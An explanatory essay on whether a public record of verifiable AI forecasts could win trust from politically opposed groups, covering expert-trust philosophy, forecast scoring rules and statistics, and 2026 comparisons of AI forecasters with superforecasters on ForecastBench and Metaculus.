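# Can a verifiable predictive track record earn an AI trust across polarized groups?

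## Why might a record of correct predictions win trust from people who disagree?

AI forecasters give probabilities for future events, such as an election result or next year's inflation rate. Anyone can compare a published forecast with what later happened. Some writers therefore hope that a good record would lead political opponents to rely on the same system, even on questions where they now disagree. Most of the relevant research comes from the United States.

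Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each ask the same AI whether a new tariff will raise prices. The AI says yes and explains import shares, exchange rates and how much of the tax importers pass on to shops. Neither voter is an economist, so neither can tell a sound explanation from a merely fluent one. But both probably already have an opinion about tariffs. In Pew Research Center's *Americans largely disapprove of Trump's tariff increases* (2026), a January survey of 8,512 US adults, 84% of Democrats expected the administration's tariffs to have mostly negative effects on the country. Among Republicans, 17% expected mostly negative effects and 49% expected benefits. The parties also differ on what a tariff is. In the survey behind the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Americans Really Think About Trade and Tariffs*, 59% of Democrats described it as a tax on foreign products that Americans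 buy, while 51% of Republicans described it as a fee that foreigners pay.

The split narrows when pollsters ask about people's own shopping. YouGov (2026) found that 69% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought tariffs had increased the prices they paid. Navigator Research's *Message Guidance on Tariff SCOTUS Ruling* reports that 88% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans think tariffs have raised their costs. The gap is still wide, but its narrowing suggests that partisans can move somewhat closer together on things they have seen for themselves. The proposal to earn trust through forecasts relies on this.

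### Trust, forecasts and contested claims

In the sense that matters for the two voters, trust is the willingness to rely on a source, and trustworthiness is whether the source deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction, calling trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. People sometimes trust frauds and ignore honest advisers. Some philosophers think trust requires more than reliance, but the tariff case needs only reliance. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) suggests that "reliance" is also the less awkward word for machines, since it is unclear what it could mean to feel betrayed by your car.

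A verifiable forecast is a probability that a source publishes before the event, on a question that will be settled by a rule set in advance. An example is "There is a 70% chance that the official US consumer price index rises by more than 3% next year." "Tariffs will hurt ordinary families" doesn't qualify, because nobody has said what would count as hurt. The outcome source is the person, agency or document that settles the question, which for the price index forecast is the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A track record is all the forecasts a source has made on a stated set of questions, with their outcomes and scores. It has to include every forecast because any source could look prescient by publishing only its correct ones.

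A contested claim is a factual claim on which political groups hold opposed beliefs. "The tariff raised prices" is one, and the price index alone cannot settle it, because prices might have risen anyway. Voters therefore can't wait and see whether the AI was right about the tariff. They would have to transfer trust, relying on its answer because it had been accurate about other things. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly suggests finding the economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, when that was a fringe view, and investing in whatever they recommend. The idea is that if general reasoning ability exists, people who were right about archaeology should also do well at economics. Whether people would make such a transfer is a separate question from whether it is justified.

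### How a novice can choose between experts

The two voters face something close to what the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called the novice/2-expert problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and a layperson who cannot judge the subject has to decide which to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig had called laypeople's reliance on experts blind. Goldman asked what evidence novices could use without becoming experts themselves, and discussed five kinds.

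A novice can't easily judge experts by their arguments, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice has no way to know whether they are true. The novice can still watch a debate and notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections standing. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise but warns that a skilled debater can fake it. Language models make the warning more pressing, since they produce polished replies on almost any subject.

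Novices can also count the experts on each side. Goldman shows with a little probability theory why this often fails. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe some hypothesis H. For someone who already knows X's view, Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A disciple who believes whatever a guru believes will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right. A thousand such disciples add none either. Credentials and ratings have the same weakness, because they amount to agreement from the experts who awarded them.

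Laypeople can more easily find evidence of interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared across a whole field is much harder for an outsider to spot.

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence for deciding whom to trust. Novices don't know enough to judge an expert's answers when they are given, but they can sometimes check them later. Goldman's explanation is that a statement is esoteric, meaning only experts can assess it, only relative to a particular time. For example, in 2000, only astronomers and people who asked one could do more than guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by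 looking up.

Now suppose that somebody makes many such statements early and keeps turning out to be right. Novices can infer that this person has some way of knowing that they themselves lack, without ever learning what it is. Luck is a poor explanation when the possible answers are numerous, as when a doctor picks the medicine that works from tens of thousands. (With yes-or-no questions luck is a much better explanation, so a forecaster needs a good many of them.)

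A track record looks promising for the tariff case in particular because the voters can judge it without following the AI's economics or agreeing with each other about anything except what happened. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) borrows from the philosopher Edward Craig the idea that a good informant must be competent and must also give inquirers a detectable sign of whether to rely on them. A public record of forecasts could be that sign. It can also count against a source. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that users who see a poor track record or repeated biases are right to withhold deference.

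Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed", largely because novices can seldom obtain anyone's record. A juror, for example, can't research the expert witnesses. An AI that published all its forecasts would remove that obstacle, but two others remain.

One difference is that Goldman's novice has no opinion on the subject, or none that he feels entitled to use, while the voters do have opinions about tariffs. Someone who is already sure that foreigners pay them can trust the AI less for saying otherwise. That person is then using the tariff answer to judge the AI, but the proposal needs people to use the AI's record to judge the tariff answer.

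The other comes from the philosopher Neil Levy (2024), whose *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* concludes that Goldman's criteria fail novices just when they don't know whom to believe. In long-running disputes, both camps have articulate speakers with good credentials, and each accuses the other of bias. They also dispute what counts as success. Climate contrarians, for example, say that scientists have manipulated the temperature record. Experts still disagree about the health effects of the 2008 recession, so a layperson has little hope of scoring anyone's predictions about lockdowns. Levy argues that disputes tend not to last when everyone can see the outcomes, so if track records could settle a live controversy, they would usually have done so already. On this view, people use Goldman's criteria only to extend their existing trust to new sources.

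Part of this objection loses force when the source makes verifiable forecasts. If the rule for judging a forecast and the source for the outcome are fixed in advance, the two sides have less room to dispute who was right, at least while both accept the agency that reports the number. The claim that people would already have used the records also assumes that the records existed, and for political judgement they mostly didn't. Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock had to build them by collecting checkable predictions from experts from the 1980s onwards and waiting to see which came true. The experts turned out to be barely better than chance, which their standing gave no reason to expect. But better scoring doesn't answer Levy's further point that an opponent can concede every success and still deny that it is relevant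 to the question in dispute.

### What would have to go right

For the two voters to end up relying on the same answer about the tariff, six things have to hold:

1. The AI's forecasts are accurate.
2. Outsiders can verify the accuracy.
3. People notice it.
4. Political opponents accept it, and don't put it down to luck or a rigged test.
5. They carry their reliance over to contested claims.
6. Their reliance survives an answer they did not want to hear.

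The proposal fails if any of these six conditions fails, so one can be fairly optimistic about each and still be unsure about the proposal. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each, it is about 53%.

AI developers have made their most visible progress on accuracy. Harford reports that the best specialised systems score 68.8 on an index where superforecasters, people chosen for their unusual accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, score 68.9. But people may not notice this accuracy. Writing for Project Syndicate, Tetlock described an optimistic view of the market for pundits, in which competition between news outlets weeds out commentators with bad records, and a sceptical view, in which the media cater to popular prejudice and famous pundits might even be less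 accurate. The philosopher Alice Huang adds in *Track Records* that laypeople rarely look into what an expert said in the past.

Huang also found a problem when everyone can see everyone else's record of predictions. In her computer simulation, agents try to estimate the bias of a coin. Each one tosses it repeatedly and predicts the next toss. In one version, the agents learn only from their own tosses. In the other, they also average in the beliefs of the agents with the best records. Under plausible settings, this averaging made the community less accurate and made an agent's standing in it a worse guide to who was right, because the agents converged too early on the opinions of a few. Her agents are investigators who copy one another, so the result doesn't carry over directly to voters consulting a machine. But it is a reason not to assume that public records and deference will together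 produce better beliefs.

### The hopeful and the doubtful case

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined left-wing and right-wing computer scientists each training a model to predict accurately. They would then use interpretability techniques, which examine the concepts inside a neural network, to find out what the model represents as true. Shulman expects their answers to match, much as scientists of different religions agree on when the dinosaurs lived. People who don't understand the work could still see that political opponents had reached the same result.

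Treating two models' agreement as evidence is an appeal to agreement between experts, so Goldman's inequality applies. If both models learned from similar text, they may share mistakes, and the second model's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Training for predictive accuracy should remove mistakes that spoil checkable forecasts, but it is less clear whether it removes other mistakes.

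Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worried that many people would distrust even an excellent record, for the same reasons that they misjudge whom to trust today. Shulman replied, in part, that not everyone has to be convinced. He argued that political leaders want policies that work, and that the political effect could be enormous if even 5% of voters switched sides because of the AI's advice. That may be true, but those voters would presumably be the ones with the weakest party ties, so an AI could swing elections while committed Democrats and Republicans trusted it no more than before.

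By July 2026 AI forecasters existed, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the pre-Clovis example, saw some reasons for hope in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. When a human forecaster gives a candidate an 11% chance, people suspect bias against the candidate. A machine "may partly escape" that suspicion, even though AIs can have political biases too. Science fiction has also taught people to expect such precise numbers from computers. And everybody can consult the same AI, so one brand could build a reputation like that of the election forecaster Nate Silver. Alexander's main hope is that trust could grow gradually. Public regard for expertise suffered after experts made some bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and people might just as gradually come to rely on AIs if they make some very good calls over the coming years.

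Alexander is pessimistic about the near future, though. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and it's unclear why one more expert on the losing side should change that. Good advice is already easy to get, but people don't ask for it. Every day, clever people post claims online that an AI would quickly show to be false, and some of them are building or investing in that same AI. This is probably the strongest evidence in the essay, although it is one person's impression.

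Alexander then ran into the problem himself when he asked two AI forecasters for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander's own movement had recently put its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty. He kept hoping for it and decided that this was not the kind of question AI forecasters are good at. He admits that this is "a bad look" in an essay about other people's stubbornness.

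The excuse may well be correct. These systems have proved themselves mostly on short-run questions about elections and wars, and AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did. But the Republican in the tariff case can likewise say that the AI is good at elections and that a tariff on this scale is a different kind of question. Alexander was also an unusually favourable test subject, since he believed the accuracy claims, had tried the products and had no partisan quarrel with the companies that made them. The treaty question was an easy case too, because people will be able to see whether the two countries sign, whereas they won't be able to see a tariff's effect on prices so directly.

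## How is a forecasting record scored, and how much can it prove?

One event rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If the United States and China never sign the treaty that Alexander asked about, FutureSearch's 1%, Preseen's 2.2% and even a forecast of 20% would all look sensible. To judge a forecaster, you have to score many forecasts and average the scores, and even a good average can be weaker evidence than it seems.

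### The Brier score and honest forecasts

The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the difference, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose an AI makes these three forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will consumer prices rise by more than 3% next year? | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
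| Will the central bank cut interest rates in March? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Will the government shut down before October? | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The average is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.16. Scores range from 0, for being certain and right every time, to 1, for being certain and wrong every time. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. The shutdown forecast contributes almost three quarters of the total because squaring makes large errors count much more than small ones.

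A forecaster who wants a good Brier score should state honest probabilities. Suppose you believe that an event has probability p, but you say q. Your expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Your forecast doesn't affect the term p(1 − p). The term (q − p)² is zero if the probability you state, q, equals the one you believe, p, and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

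Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, someone who believes p and forecasts q would have an expected score of p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so someone who believes 70% would do best by claiming 100%, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a less obvious flaw in the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The rule multiplied the Brier score by the fraction of the time a question was open that the person had a forecast in place. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks, and otherwise resolves no after a year. A forecast for the first two weeks covers the whole period if the answer is yes,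 but only 2 weeks out of 52 if it is no, so exaggerating early does little harm to the score when the answer is no. Someone who believed 10% would get the best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes extreme forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2 (higher is better), and anyone who said 0% scores minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares that person to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome. The mathematics department at York, where MacKay works,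 switched its football prediction tournament to logarithmic scores after 2014, and some players finished on minus infinity.

The logarithmic score seems the better test for an adviser that people consult about rare disasters, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters. The Brier score, where lower is better, mostly rewards skill on close questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events but no skill on the coin-flip questions gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin-flip questions does better, with an average of about 0.10. Paleka and colleagues recommend publishing both the logarithmic and Brier scores.

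Averages of squared errors are also hard to interpret. ForecastBench, a benchmark on which the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with people, now converts the Brier score into a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. The 68.8 and 68.9 that Harford quotes appear to be on this scale, which would make both Brier scores about 0.097.

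### Calibration is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is easy to explain to voters, and it is also easy to achieve without knowing much. If half of a set of questions turn out yes, then answering 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anybody. A good forecaster must also tell likely events from unlikely ones. MacKay sets out a standard way of splitting the Brier score to show both abilities:

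Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. Discrimination (technically "resolution") measures how much the frequency of events differs between the forecaster's high and low forecasts. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from those frequencies.

Two forecasters answer the same ten questions, five of which turn out yes. The first says 50% every time and scores 0.25 − 0 + 0 = 0.25. The second says 80% for five questions, four of which turn out yes, and 20% for the other five, one of which turns out yes, and scores 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from discrimination.

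Judging by calibration alone can favour the worse forecaster. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them will. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This observer looks badly calibrated because one of the five front-runners, or 20%, won, even though the forecast was more useful. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, at about 0.0085 for the observer and 0.0099 for the uninformed forecaster.

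Measured calibration also depends on chance. If a perfect forecaster gives 100 independent events a 70% chance, about 70 should happen, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. The count will fall within two standard deviations, roughly 61 to 79, about 95% of the time. An opponent who sees 63 and calls the AI overconfident therefore has no real evidence, and neither does a supporter who sees 66 and calls it sound. A forecaster whose "70%" events happen only 60% of the time would also land in that range nearly half the time.

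### Baselines and question difficulty

A Brier score, where lower is better, has to be compared with a baseline. In a place where it rains one day in ten, someone who says 10% every morning scores 0.09, so even 0.10 can be a poor score. The baseline might be the historical frequency, a market price or the score of a group of human forecasters on the same questions. Comparing averages from different sets of questions can be misleading. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on 334 questions and reported a score of 0.135. An earlier study had recorded 0.149 for a human crowd, but Lu warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable because the crowd answered different questions.

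AI makes this problem worse, because developers release new models all the time and each one answers whatever questions are open. ForecastBench deals with it by estimating how difficult each question was. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For questions from prediction markets, difficulty is measured as the market's squared error. Suppose one AI scores 0.05 on a question where the market scored 0.02, and another scores 0.18 where the market scored 0.24. The first AI has the better raw score, but it did 0.03 worse than the market, while the second did 0.06 better. For questions without a market, a statistical model estimates the forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty together. If forecasters who usually do well all did badly on a question, it was probably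 hard.

In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) reports that the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill in the institute's simulations, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. The adjustment helps a lot, but comparing the newest models with the superforecasters still requires extrapolation, because the superforecasters made their ForecastBench forecasts in 2024 and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the two groups can be compared only through other models that came in between.

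The adjustment also makes a record harder for outsiders to follow. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. The formula adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, and that average had gone up. The change was proper, but a voter who already suspected the test was rigged could easily mistake it for tampering.

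### How many questions does a comparison need?

When an AI and a group of superforecasters answer the same questions, we can compare them by subtracting one Brier score from the other on each question and averaging the differences. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) explains that this pairing removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. Pairing can also reveal that one forecaster is slightly better on every question. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), separate error margins for the two averages would probably hide that advantage.

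If the differences have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent differences has a standard error of s/√n. For a realistic gap, take the 0.017 Brier points by which superforecasters led the best AI systems in January 2026, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Assume that s is 0.15. The gap equals two standard errors when

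n = (2 × 0.15 / 0.017)² ≈ 310.

Two standard errors is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the measured gap will come out smaller than the true gap about half the time, so a study with 310 questions would miss a real difference of this size about as often as it found one. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors:

n = (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.017)² ≈ 610.

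The 0.15 is a reasonable assumption for forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 15 percentage points, because MacKay shows that the luck of the outcomes contributes a standard deviation per question no larger than that typical difference. If they differ by 10 points, the two question counts fall to about 140 and 270. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed, so finding a gap of 0.0085 would take about 2,400.

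With too few questions, almost any two competent forecasters will look equal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally accurate.

All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, and political questions often aren't. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, consider a forecaster who predicts the winner in N states at each of T elections. If whether the forecaster is right in one state has a correlation of ρ with being right in another state that year, the variance of the measured accuracy is

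σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks only the part with N in it. The other part shrinks only as more elections take place. With a correlation of 0.3, for illustration, 50 states in one election tell you about as much as three independent states would.

Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of outperforming a pundit who tosses a coin. They also simulated elections in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right, and scored it state by state against four rival forecasts. They needed between 14 and 22 elections to tell it apart from the rivals.

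An AI can do much better than this by forecasting many different things. ForecastBench asks 500 questions every two weeks, so an AI could answer a few hundred that are reasonably independent. But a year's forecasts about prices, wages and interest rates might all depend on one tariff decision. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions needed rises from 610 to about 2,300. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) allows for this by treating each source of questions, rather than each question, as the unit of evidence.

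### How a record can mislead

The simplest way to get a good average is to answer easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with a Brier score of p(1 − p) should, to protect that average, skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. For example, a forecaster who scores 0.16 should avoid everything between 20% and 80%, even when they know the exact probability. An AI company could likewise improve its record by leaving out close elections, which are probably the forecasts partisans would most like to check. Comparing the AI with a baseline on the same questions removes most of the benefit, and having someone other than the company choose the questions is safer still.

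Leaving out failures can improve a record even more. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 events a 70% chance each, but the true chance is 50% and 500 of them happen. If the company deletes 286 of the 500 misses, about 70% of the remaining events happened, and the AI looks perfectly calibrated. Missing answers can also distort a record without any dishonesty, because models don't fail to answer at random. ForecastBench therefore requires a model to answer at least 95% of its questions and counts each missing answer as a 50% forecast.

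A forecast can also be worthless because the answer had already leaked. Waiting for events takes months, so developers often run backtests, in which they ask a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. Paleka and colleagues found several ways the answer can leak. If someone in 2025 tests a model on the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", the model can work out that the answer is no, because the tester already has an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. When they searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became widely known only with the pandemic.

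Even a partial leak of the outcome can greatly improve a backtest score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast towards the true outcome. A leak that moves it halfway halves the error and cuts the squared error by three quarters. The usual check for leaks is whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions settled after their training data ended. Four still looked contaminated, because models legitimately know more about the period just after their training than about later months. They also prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate leaked answers from skill. Publishing each forecast before the event avoids this problem, so verifiable forecasts are better evidence than backtests.

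Some accurate forecasts are copies of market prices. ForecastBench gives models the market price for some questions, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The model submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculated that the benchmark's own basic models scored about 51.5 on market questions without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, complains in *Not So Fast* that nobody has examined whether the top systems copy the price too.

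An AI that copies a market price can give a voter good odds on an election, but the copied price is no evidence that the AI can reason about questions no market covers. The effect of last year's tariff on prices is probably one of those questions. Whether trust should carry over to them therefore depends on how much the AI's forecasts add to the information in the market price.

The leader of a large field may just be lucky. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one will get all ten right. MacKay won York's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 Brier points, but estimates that ruling out luck would take a margin of about 0.02 and concludes that the win was probably lucky. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. Two beat it at the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is about what chance would produce, and none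 did after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus still takes those two seriously because other people had singled them out beforehand.

Luck can also favor a forecaster with a political bias. Paleka and colleagues describe an AI that has to predict US politics in 2025 without knowing who will win the 2024 election. The honest approach is to average over both outcomes, but an AI that assumes one winner has about an even chance of an outstanding score, because so many of the questions depend on the election. If two AI advisers each leaned towards a different party, one would come out of the election with a superb record on dozens of questions, and the winning party's supporters would have what looks like proof that their adviser was better. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the result. To account for a partisan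 tilt, evaluators would have to wait for elections that different parties win.

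## How accurate are AI forecasters at the end of 2026?

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-run questions about politics, economics and world events. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench and Metaculus, a public forecasting site where AI bots compete against professional forecasters. On both, the remaining gap between AIs and humans is too small to measure reliably. It is much less clear how well AIs predict the effects of a policy, which is what the two voters wanted to know about the tariff.

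### How a forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that makes them do research before they answer. Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch for Astral Codex Ten, asking whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system split the research among several copies of the model, which looked into topics such as home air-cleaning technology. It gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

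*AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from the hedge fund Bridgewater, explains how such a system turns its reading into a probability. Several agents work on the question separately. Each one searches the news, uses what it finds to choose its next search, and then states a probability. These probabilities vary a good deal, because one agent may miss an important article and another may start from the wrong historical frequency. Averaging them works well, and better than asking another model to read all the answers and settle on one, because that model gives too much weight to outliers. Bridgewater's system instead has a supervisor that looks for points where the agents disagree and runs extra searches to settle them.

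The last step corrects for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. A model might give 60% when 85% would be right. Bridgewater uses Platt scaling, which in a simple form raises the odds to a power chosen using results on past questions. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 60% into 69% and 80% into 94%, and leaves 50% unchanged. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That improvement is almost as large as the superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench in January 2026.

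Search matters far more. Without it, Bridgewater's system had a Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test. An AI can also read things that few human forecasters would get to. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, describes its agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. These agents still can't open some web pages that people can, and they sometimes make mistakes with probabilities.

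### AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench

Each ForecastBench round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated records, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflict. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute considers them the better test of human-like judgement, because language models are especially good at looking up data and working out how often something has happened before.

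In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions and clearly beat the best model. AIs caught up with them on dataset questions in May 2026. That spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still reported a superforecaster lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. In July, the institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi's system also scored higher than the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time an AI had done so. By August, according to Dominus, Cassi led on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6.

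The July evidence for parity was stronger for Cassi's system than for the others. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin about 41% of the time by chance. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was 14–16%. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

These are all specialised systems. In the autumn figures that Harford reports, the best scored 68.8, the general public 62.8 and ordinary language models just over 61. ForecastBench tests ordinary models without access to news, so a chatbot that can search the web may do better. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind the specialised ones. Even so, if a voter hears that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters and then asks the free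 chatbot on their phone, they are relying on a different system from the one with the record.

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. It had published no results by early December, so the comparison still depends on what people predicted in 2024.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus compares people and AIs on the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 contest, ten professionals answered 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organisers hid these forecasts from the bots. They also picked the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on other questions, so that no bot could make the team through lucky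 guesses on the questions used for the comparison.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the humans did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
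| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 41% to outcomes that the professionals gave 50%, and −0.26 if they gave 49.9%. The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result, with a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. But the p-value also implies a standard error of about 3.2 points (the table's last interval uses this error), so either team could truly be several points better.

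In the summer, four individual professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bot team did as well as it did because Metaculus had chosen good bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about the same as the chosen bots in 2024.

AIs have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's AI came third. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, de Neufville found that a bot called laertes was in first place and that AIs held five of the top ten places. Forecasters on the site had earlier given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. The autumn Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

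Luck can have a large effect over just fifty questions, though. When Alexander looked at the summer standings in July, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Metaculus's own bots, which use a simple prompt, have done only respectably. The one that entered the spring Cup came 33rd of 1,130, or 33rd of the 54 who answered most of the questions.

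### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's forecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. A randomised trial found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same flaw.

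This is a good objection to ForecastBench, but it applies less to Metaculus, where the professionals forecast in 2026 and could talk to one another. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's contests as evidence that professionals were ahead "by a large margin". That was a fair description of the 2024 and 2025 contests, but not of the two in 2026.

Good Judgment also objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, seem to reward access to data rather than judgement. According to its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters made similar points when the institute surveyed them about AI progress. One superforecaster added that with so many AI systems taking part, one would eventually beat the human score by chance.

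Access to data may not be an unfair advantage. A voter who wants to know next year's inflation rate has no reason to mind if the AI won by reading more statistics. But if the voter then asks about something on which there are few statistics, the AI's record gives less reason to expect a good answer.

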